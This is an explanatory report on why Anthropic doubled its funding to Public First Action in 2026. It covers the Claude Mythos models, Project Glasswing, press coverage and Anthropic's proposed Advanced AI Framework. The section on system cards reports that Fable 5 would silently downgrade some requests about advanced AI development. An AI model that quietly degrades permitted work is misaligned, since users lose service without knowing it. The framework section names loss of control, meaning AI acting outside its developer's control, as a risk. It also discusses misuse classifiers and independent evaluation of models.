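# Claude Mythos and Anthropic's reasons for doubling its AI policy funding in July 2026

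## The donations, the groups involved and the Mythos models

On 21 July 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a US nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on AI. Anthropic had already given the group $20 million in February. To explain the timing of the new gift, Anthropic (2026) first cited its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company argued that governments would need time to prepare for models like this and so should start at once.

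Anthropic's second gift equalled its first, doubling its total support to $40 million. The announcement is dated Tuesday 21 July, but most press reports appeared the next day, and Reuters, in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), dated the statement itself Wednesday 22 July.

Anthropic announced the first gift on 12 February, before the public knew of Mythos Preview. In that statement Anthropic (2026) listed four policy priorities that it shared with Public First Action:

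- transparency from the companies that build the most powerful models;
- a federal framework for governing AI, with opposition to preemption (a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter) unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted rules on the nearest serious risks, which it named as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic says that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. The second gift was arranged, or at least became public, late. On 30 June a person familiar with the matter told the news site Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*).

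### Public First Action and its super PACs

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, launched Public First Action in late 2025. They set it up to counter Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter regulation.

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt nonprofit that the US tax agency, the IRS, calls a social welfare organisation. Such groups may lobby for legislation as their main activity, and may also do some work for or against candidates as long as that isn't their main activity. Citation Needed, Molly White's publication tracking technology companies' political spending, calls Public First Action a "dark money group" because a 501(c)(4) does not have to disclose its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's two gifts because Anthropic chose to announce them.

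A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help elect or defeat federal candidates, but may not give money to the candidates or their parties. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court struck down the limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently of campaigns, as USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* explains. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. However, the original source of the money does not always become public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out. If a company gives to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor.

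Press accounts differ on how many super PACs work alongside Public First Action. Reuters counted two, while Axios named three:

- Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats and which Carson leads;
- Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans and which Stewart leads;
- Public First, which is bipartisan.

Election filings support the higher number. Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), a registration form filed with the FEC on 6 August, lists both Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First on the line for connected organisations and affiliated committees. A version dated 30 January lists the same two names, so the three committees were already linked before Anthropic's first gift. Reuters probably left out Public First because that committee does not campaign directly. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), a database of FEC filings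 run by a publication on AI politics, Public First had spent nothing of its own on races by 2 December but had passed money to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

Reuters also wrote that the committees "give money to candidates", but Transformer classes all three as super PACs, which are not allowed to do that. Super PACs instead spend their own money to support or oppose candidates.

Public First Action, the nonprofit that received Anthropic's $40 million, is easy to confuse with Public First, one of the super PACs. Journalists often use "Public First" for the whole network. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), for example, names "Public First" as the recipient of the February gift.

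Public First Action is the largest donor to both Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, according to Transformer's figures. The super PAC Public First relies more on individuals, many of whom work at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million, and people who list Anthropic as their employer gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that Transformer reports it had raised by 30 September. These personal gifts are separate from the company's donations and are not covered by Anthropic's restriction on election spending.

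The nonprofit can also advertise in its own name. Its FEC profile, *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC*, lists it as a filer of "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite messages that refer to a federal candidate and reach the relevant voters shortly before an election.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is older and was richer for most of the period. It launched in August 2025 as a network of super PACs with about $100 million in funding. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it would back AI-friendly politicians of both parties, oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, and align itself with David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Like the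 Public First network, it has one arm for Republicans, American Mission, and one for Democrats, Think Big.

Four people supplied nearly all the money that the lead committee had raised by 31 March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. NOTUS (2026) reported that other donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The $125 million figure often cited in coverage is for the second half of 2025 and includes affiliated super PACs and nonprofits as well as the lead committee.

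The political rivalry is also a commercial one, since OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) presents Anthropic as an outlier in its industry because its peers had backed groups that stress innovation and oppose a patchwork of state rules.

The two networks clashed most directly in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First backed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent against him, and he lost. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that both networks then spent far less on congressional races before the midterm elections of 3 November.

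### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

Anthropic's argument in July rests on what Mythos Preview can do to software, and three terms from computer security are necessary to follow it.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to make the software do something it should not, such as crash, leak data or hand over control of the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so an attacker who finds it first can try to exploit it before a fix exists.

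Two cases Anthropic published in April show the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most of the world's servers, and chained them into an exploit. Someone with an ordinary user account could use it to take complete control of the machine.

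The maintainers of both systems have since issued patches (updates that remove a flaw). A patch only protects those who install it, and there is often a long delay between discovery, patch and installation, so researchers usually tell the developers privately and withhold the details from the public. They conventionally publish 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first.

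### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company attributed the model's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

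The company did not put the model on general sale. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to have a lead. Another reason was the lack of adequate safeguards. In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had developed protections strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and potentially causing severe harm.

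Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it generally, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity.

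On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers to the power, water and healthcare sectors. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model, meaning that its cyber abilities are about equal to those of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described the launch as a change of position on a kind of model that the company had at first considered too dangerous to release.

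Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The same happens with suspected distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train a competing model. Anthropic reported that this switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5 so that security teams could use the model's full abilities. It described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price.

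On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it called Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and said it had worked on them for a few months.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated 12 June, disclosed a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. By the time of the second donation, the public had been able to use a Mythos-class model, with safeguards, for a little over three weeks in total.

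On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use models with fewer restrictions, and began moving Glasswing members into it.

### Timeline, February to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic announces its first $20 million gift to Public First Action |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
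| 22 May | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities found, and still withholds Mythos-class models from the public |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing takes in about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them |
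| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access to both models returns |
| 21 July | Anthropic announces its second $20 million gift |
| 22 July | Most press reports of the second gift appear |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program, which is to absorb Glasswing's members |
| 3 November | US midterm elections |

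## Anthropic's stated reason and how the press reported it

Anthropic explained its second gift in a short announcement dated 21 July 2026 (the July statement). Under the heading "Why now?" it cited the rapid progress of AI in general and then Claude Mythos Preview, the only model it named. Some journalists presented Mythos as the main reason for the gift, others didn't mention it, and the Wall Street Journal treated the gift as spending on the midterm elections.

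### The argument in the July statement

Anthropic did not write the July statement as a formal argument, but the reasoning follows a clear order:

1. AI models are improving rapidly.
2. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.
3. In the wrong hands, models like this could threaten critical systems, from hospitals to the energy grid.
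4. Governments need time to build the capacity to contain such risks, so they need to start now.
5. Transparency from AI companies is not enough on its own.
6. The policy debate needs more public attention, and the gift to Public First Action is one way to raise it.

Mythos Preview's findings are the best supported part of Anthropic's stated reason. Anthropic had published details of individual flaws in April, and by 22 May it and its partners had counted more than 10,000. In its July statement, Anthropic still used "thousands", the figure from the April launch.

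Anthropic only asserted that models are improving rapidly. Readers cannot judge a rate of improvement from a single model. Anthropic came closer to giving them a comparison in its announcement of the first gift on 12 February (the February statement), where it described redesigning a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because successive AI models beat each version.

For the warning about hospitals and the energy grid to come true, a hostile group would have to obtain a comparable model, find a vulnerability in a system that matters, turn it into a working exploit and use it before the defenders install a patch. Project Glasswing addresses the race to patch, and the July statement describes it in those terms. But Anthropic did not say how soon a hostile group might have such a model, or how likely an attack was. It could have repeated its 2 June forecast that many other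 AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, which would have made the case for acting quickly much stronger.

Anthropic also did not estimate how long governments would need or say what they would have to build. Readers can reasonably assume that if AI models change in months and laws take years, a government that waits for a serious attack will respond too late.

In the July statement, Anthropic explained more about what people stand to gain. It listed faster drug discovery, new treatments, longer lives and economic growth, and wrote that protection against the risks has to come first if people are to enjoy any of these benefits. It gave no argument for putting protection first. A supporter of lighter regulation could accept every claim about Mythos Preview and still disagree with that priority, arguing that early restrictions would delay the treatments and the growth.

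Anthropic said transparency is insufficient because the most powerful models are advancing so quickly. Speed only partly explains this, since a company could publish its test results as fast as it builds its models. The more important problem is that publishing a danger does not give anyone the power to stop it. Anthropic implied as much in its Advanced AI Framework, which asks for governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose penalties and, ultimately, slow or block a dangerous model. Anthropic describes the framework as a proposal for dealing with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models in the near term.

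The July statement contains a second argument, about international competition, which does not depend on Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its democratic allies lead in AI but that the lead is "tenuous". It did not name China, but it cited its own paper *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, which is about competition between the US and China. To protect the lead, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against illicit access to American models and against distillation.

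The July statement presents distillation as a threat to American leadership and does not mention it in the section on Mythos. Anthropic could have connected the two arguments: if a Mythos-class model is dangerous in the wrong hands, distillation is one way for the wrong people to get similar abilities.

### From a security danger to a donation

Anthropic gave its reason for responding with a $20 million donation to a campaign group in one sentence at the end of the July statement, calling the donation one way of trying to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". Salience means how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. For example, someone can firmly support AI regulation and still vote entirely on the cost of living.

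This is the least argued step. It relies on at least three further claims:

- a lack of public attention is what holds back better AI policy;
- Public First Action can raise that attention;
- the money does more good there than it would elsewhere.

Anthropic did not defend any of them in July. The money could also have paid people to fix flaws in hospital software, which is the most direct response to them. Anthropic had funded some of this work through Project Glasswing, with usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Its cash gifts to Public First Action were ten times those donations. Anthropic did not compare the two approaches, but they aren't necessarily inconsistent. Repairs deal with the flaws that defenders can find today, while laws could also cover future models and other companies.

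Anthropic could also have spent more on lobbying, meaning direct contact with officials and lawmakers. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), published on the date of the July statement, reported from federal disclosures that Anthropic had spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the year. The second gift alone was more than five times that amount. In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, which are also the main subjects of the July statement. A company that wanted to raise salience would have reason to prefer a public campaign, which reaches voters rather than officials.

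Anthropic gave the missing argument in its February statement, citing a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It added that there were few organised efforts to mobilise people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. This is a clear reason to fund a campaign group, but it concerns political spending rather than any model's capabilities.

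By July that reason was also weaker. Public First Action announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so about three quarters of the total came from other donors. Axios reported that Brad Carson, the group's co-founder, told supporters that the effort to counter opponents of regulation "is winning" and that voters firmly favoured safeguards. Carson was raising money and had reason to sound confident, and Leading the Future still had a great deal of cash for the autumn. Even so, it had become harder to argue that almost nobody was funding the case for regulation, and Anthropic did not repeat the point.

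### What changed between February and July

The two statements differ in the dangers they describe, the evidence they use and the rules they ask for.

| | February statement | July statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Automated cyberattacks, which were already happening; help with making weapons; AI systems acting against their users' intentions and out of their control | Attacks on critical systems with models like Mythos Preview; catastrophic harm in general; authoritarian use of AI |
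| Evidence of progress | The move from simple chatbots in 2023 to agents that complete complex tasks; the repeatedly redesigned hiring test | The vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found |
| State of regulation | No official guardrails, and no federal framework in prospect | New transparency laws in several states |
| Main request to developers | Transparency about how they manage risks | Testing, publication of results, independent evaluation and strong security, with government enforcement |
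| Preemption of state laws | Opposed, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | No mention |
| Competition with other countries | Export controls on AI chips | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against illicit access and distillation |
| Use of the money | Public education, promoting safeguards and keeping the US ahead in AI | Public education and policy work, with no use of either gift to influence an election |

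Mythos cannot explain the first $20 million gift, which Anthropic announced nearly eight weeks before it announced the model. Anthropic may already have had some idea of what its next model could do, but it did not give that as a reason. It cited cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and the lack of federal rules, and those reasons were enough for it to give as much as it did in July.

At most, then, Mythos explains why Anthropic gave a second time. Before mentioning the model in its July statement, Anthropic recalled the aims of its first donation and wrote that the case for those policies "has only gotten stronger". So it presented Mythos Preview as further support for a position it already held. The model is still the statement's leading example and its only specific evidence of danger. The other reasons it gives for acting in July are competition with authoritarian states and a general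 claim about progress.

Anthropic named a narrower range of dangers in July than in February. In February it also wrote about jobs, child protection and biological weapons, but in July it mentioned none of these, nor the possibility that an AI system might escape its users' control. Anthropic did not explain the change, which probably reflects its choice of Mythos Preview as the example. Anthropic could point to thousands of real flaws that Mythos Preview had found, while loss of control is much harder to show to the public.

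Anthropic's requests became tougher, and Mythos may explain this better than it explains the size of the gift. Anthropic chose not to put Mythos Preview on general sale. Under a law that required only transparency, another company with a similar model could publish the same worrying test results and then release the model to everyone. To prevent that, a government would need the power to intervene. The July statement mentions both the voluntary restriction and the request for a power to block releases, but Anthropic did not connect them.

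In February Anthropic also denied that the policies were for its own benefit, and said that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. It gave no such assurance in July. In July it wrote that the money from both gifts had to be kept out of elections, a restriction missing from the February statement. Journalists who covered the first donation from that statement alone could not have known about the restriction.

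### What the July statement left out

The July statement accurately describes Mythos Preview as a model that Anthropic gave to a limited set of defenders. But six weeks earlier, on 9 June, the company had put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release. Anthropic said at the launch that it had made Fable 5 safe for general use and that the model was more capable than any it had previously made generally available. Coverage at the time led with the move to general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed that the company had gone from calling existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. Someone who read only the July statement would assume that Anthropic still restricted such models to selected organisations.

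The warning is about "models like this" in the wrong hands, but by 21 July almost anyone could use one, with safeguards attached. If the safeguards work, Anthropic's public product adds little to the danger, and most of the risk comes from stolen or copied models and from less careful companies. If they don't work, Anthropic has increased the danger itself. The company could have cited either possibility to support its request for independent evaluation, since customers and governments cannot easily tell whether the safeguards work.

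The July statement also omits the June export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had announced the end of those controls three weeks earlier. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the Trump administration had cited security concerns and that the two sides had settled into a "fragile truce". The controls are relevant to the claim that governments need time to build capacity, because the administration had acted against a Mythos-class model within three days of its release. Anthropic did not explain the omission, but it may have wanted to avoid reopening the dispute.

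### Press coverage of the second gift

Axios gave the fullest account of Anthropic's reason. It reported the company as saying that increasingly powerful models, "including its own Mythos model", and the risks they pose had driven its decision to double the donation. The word "driven" is Axios' own. Anthropic had cited Mythos Preview as an example of rapid progress but had not called it the cause of the gift. The paraphrase is still fair, because Anthropic gave the example directly under the heading "Why now?". Axios also quoted the sentence about salience, but observed that AI was becoming an increasingly salient election issue anyway.

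The Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (2026) names Mythos in its summary but not in its headline, which refers to "growing AI safety concerns". According to the summary, Anthropic donated $40 million "as Claude Mythos raises security concerns ahead of US midterms". Many readers will take "as" to mean that the concerns caused the donation, though strictly it means only that the two happened at the same time. They will also connect Mythos with the full $40 million, although Anthropic had given half of it before announcing the model.

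A reader of Reuters would not have learned that Mythos was involved. The agency did not report any of Anthropic's reasons for acting in July. It described the gift as the AI sector's latest attempt to increase its influence while the federal government was considering more oversight. It concentrated on Public First Action and its affiliated committees, and named three candidates whom those committees had supported:

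- Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska;
- Kevin Hern, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Oklahoma;
- Brian Poindexter, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in Ohio.

Reuters included Anthropic's assurance that the donation could not be used to influence an election. It explained that groups like Public First Action may run advertisements about a political issue without telling viewers how to vote. Its report is therefore more useful on where the money might go than on why Anthropic gave it.

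*Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, from the business news site PYMNTS, also omits Mythos, but it does report one of the company's reasons, quoting the passage in which Anthropic called transparency insufficient. A reader who saw only that article would conclude that the company gave more money because the new state laws did not go far enough. The July statement does include that reason, but each outlet selected a different part of the same short text.

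#### The gift as election spending

The Wall Street Journal described the money as midterm spending in its headline, "Anthropic Doubles Midterm Spending to $40 Million to Push AI Regulation". Anthropic did not mention the midterms in its July statement, and it said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

Coverage soon obscured where the description came from. PULSE's *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (2026), a news aggregator's summary compiled from headlines, repeated the claim that Anthropic had doubled its midterm spending and credited it to both the Wall Street Journal and Anthropic. It also said that the $40 million included a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which wrongly suggests that the rest went elsewhere.

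Some press reports described Anthropic's funding as election spending before Mythos. *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report on the first gift, said the company would spend the money to back political candidates, citing the company's statement. That February statement says that Public First Action would work with politicians of any party who shared its priorities, not that the money would back candidates. Bloomberg Government's headline also described the gift as a pledge to candidates, while Axios called the recipient an advocacy group and mentioned its links to super PACs separately. In Reuters's July report, Rozen instead called the recipient a "lobbying organization".

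Reporters had some grounds for connecting the July donation to the elections. Anthropic announced it 15 weeks before the midterms, and the recipient has three affiliated super PACs. In its July statement, Anthropic also asked "policymakers and candidates" to propose measures against AI risks. Five days before the announcement, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, had reported Dario Amodei's personal gift to a committee that exists to spend on elections. These facts make it reasonable to see the donation as part of a wider effort before the midterms, but they do not show that Anthropic's own $40 million paid for campaigning.

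#### Other explanations in the press

Some coverage offered reasons that Anthropic had not given. According to PYMNTS's summary, The Wall Street Journal presented Public First as a counterweight to Leading the Future, whose position on AI it compared to the White House's. The newspaper suggested that the new gift could revive the feud between Anthropic and the administration. It also reported critics' charge that Anthropic wants regulation to hinder its competitors, and the company's reply that its concern about safety is authentic.

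The rivalry with Leading the Future is the best supported of these explanations. Anthropic mentioned well-funded opponents in February, though not in July, and Public First Action exists to counter Leading the Future.

Axios suggested a more commercial reason for the rise in AI companies' lobbying: the administration's decisions now directly shaped how the companies built and released their models. The spending figures fit this explanation. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in six months than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. OpenAI, which had also faced government delays to its latest model, reported its highest quarterly total so far, $1.2 million.

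The same pressure may have encouraged Anthropic to give more to Public First Action. But the June export controls, like Mythos, came too late to explain the first $20 million.

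## The rules Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, the day after it released Claude Fable 5. In its July statement, Anthropic took its main requests from the framework, which it called the strongest policy proposal so far from any leading AI developer or policymaker.

The framework is a 19-page proposal written mainly for the US federal government. Part 1 sets out duties for the companies that build the most capable models, and ways for a government agency to enforce them. Part 2 lists public investments that would make biological attacks and cyberattacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Anthropic wrote that it was more confident about some parts than others, and the power to block dangerous models is among the least settled.

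### From transparency to a power to block

A year earlier, Anthropic had asked for much less. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks. With each model they released, they would also publish a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and their results. Lying about compliance would be illegal, but no outside evaluator would check a company's conclusions, and no government body could stop a release. Anthropic wanted the rules to stay "lightweight and flexible", and argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing AI go out of date within months.

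In December 2025 Anthropic still praised SB 53, California's new transparency law, for preserving flexibility.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the danger would take, so early laws might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Transparency was meant to produce evidence for better-targeted rules later. Amodei now considered the risks "clearly here" and gave Mythos Preview as the most emblematic example.

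The two proposals partly support this account. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would require companies to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and of harm from AI systems acting on their own. The 2026 framework lists four risks, including hacking, which the 2025 proposal did not list. However, Anthropic's February statement had already asked for rules on cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview cannot be the only reason for the addition.

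Anthropic also cited the speed of AI progress as a reason to keep rules light in 2025 and to make them stronger in 2026. The two positions are compatible if the law leaves technical details to people who can update them. The framework mostly does this, and it contains no fixed test or pass mark. But nobody has defined how much risk is too much, so an agency deciding whether to block a model would have to interpret the phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

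Amodei thanked Brad Carson, the co-founder of Public First Action, for comments on drafts of the essay. Carson had therefore helped review Anthropic's case for these rules about six weeks before the company's second gift to the group he helps lead.

### Which companies and risks the framework covers

A covered developer is a company that develops models that take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) to train. The company must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

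The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the proposal would cover. The proposal would exempt more companies than the revenue threshold of around $100 million that Anthropic had suggested in 2025.

Covered developers would have to deal with four kinds of risk:

- biological weapons;
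- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its developer's control;
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three.

These thresholds measure a company's size rather than the danger of its models. A smaller company could build a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, perhaps by distilling a larger one, and have no duties under the rules. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later. It also wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. A growing start-up would take on all the duties at once when it passed the thresholds, which is one reason for the charge that the rules favour established companies like Anthropic.

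### What developers would have to do

A covered developer would have six main duties:

- **Safety framework.** Publish and follow a document explaining how it evaluates each risk and decides whether to release a model, name the executive responsible, and certify its compliance every year.
- **System cards.** Publish one when it gives the general public access to a model that is materially more capable, in any of the four risk areas, than any it has deployed before. The same applies if the model has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.
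- **Risk reports.** Publish, at least every six months, an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. This covers every model that outsiders can use and any substantially riskier model in use inside the company.
- **Incident reports.** Tell the agency about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Examples are the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a loss of control that injures someone.
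- **Independent evaluation.** Engage at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and regularly from then on.
- **Security programme.** Protect its models and training systems against outsiders and insiders, test those defences regularly and watch for distillation.

Companies could remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from public documents, but the evaluator would see the full versions and report on whether the omissions were appropriate. This improves on the rival framework OpenAI published on 2 June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) found that the proposal let the developer decide what to withhold, with nobody to settle disputes.

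Publication can change what a company does even without an agency. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. AI researchers and other users objected, and Anthropic agreed to be more open about the downgrades. But they could object only after the model was on sale.

### The independent evaluator

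Under the framework, the evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and could question its staff. It would then publish a review of the latest risk report, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

Anthropic admits that there is no mature profession of independent evaluators yet. Khan criticized OpenAI's plan for the same reason, adding that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan thinks building what is missing would take years, while Anthropic allows six months. An evaluator could start sooner by checking whether a company's reasoning is sound, which doesn't require a standard test. But a company could easily contest a decision to block its model if the decision relied on a method that other experts didn't accept.

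Companies might also choose lenient evaluators, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic would require evaluators to certify their independence and bar them from having a financial interest in the developer. It also suggests, but would not require, that agencies rate evaluators, assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases, and pay them from a common fund. Without these stronger protections, developers would choose their own evaluators.

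Khan suggested that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. Anthropic's framework allows for this and describes it as the ideal. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, but it has only about 30 staff, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

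Anthropic's conduct shows why voluntary testing is unreliable. *Policy*, a page on its website, says that the company submits its systems to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute before release. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. The framework would not have prevented this, because it requires only one qualified evaluator and lets the company choose it.

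Amodei later went further and called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. These evaluators could notice a dangerous change between risk reports, which an evaluator who reviews a report every six months might miss.

### How an agency could block a model

Anthropic recommends some enforcement measures regardless of which system a government chooses. The law would ban intentionally false or misleading statements about safety and protect whistleblowers. An agency could seek civil penalties from companies that failed to carry out evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and scale with a company's global annual revenue, so that the largest companies could not treat them as a minor cost. Anthropic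 does not suggest a percentage of revenue.

The framework is less definite about blocking models. It presents "a range of options" and says that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Amodei takes a firmer position in his essay, where he compares AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify. He writes that the release of a model that falls short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". The July statement also calls for a way to slow or block dangerous models, but doesn't mention that the details are optional.

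Under the approach that Anthropic describes in most detail, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The company has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

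The agency could then seek fines for deploying models with inadequate safeguards, or a ban on deploying more covered models until the company fixed the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic also suggests three limits on this power. First, the agency might have to sue for remedies rather than impose them itself. It could still impose temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them. Second, under what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Third, it would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could challenge its remedies through a fast-track court process. These limits would not satisfy people who object to any AI agency, such as David Sacks.

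The limits on the agency's discretion would give the evaluator most of the power. A company is unlikely to release a product after publishing a finding that it is catastrophically dangerous, so the fourth violation would usually depend on the independent evaluation. If the agency's scientists thought an evaluator had been too lenient, they could question its qualifications, time or access, but they could not overrule its conclusion. These limits would matter much less if the government became the evaluator, as Anthropic would ideally like.

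The FAA comparison also suggests an inspection before release, which the framework does not clearly require. The evaluator reviews the most recent risk report, the company publishes a system card when it deploys a model, and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". An agency could stop a company's next release because of an earlier violation. In most other cases, it would act on a new model only after people had started using it.

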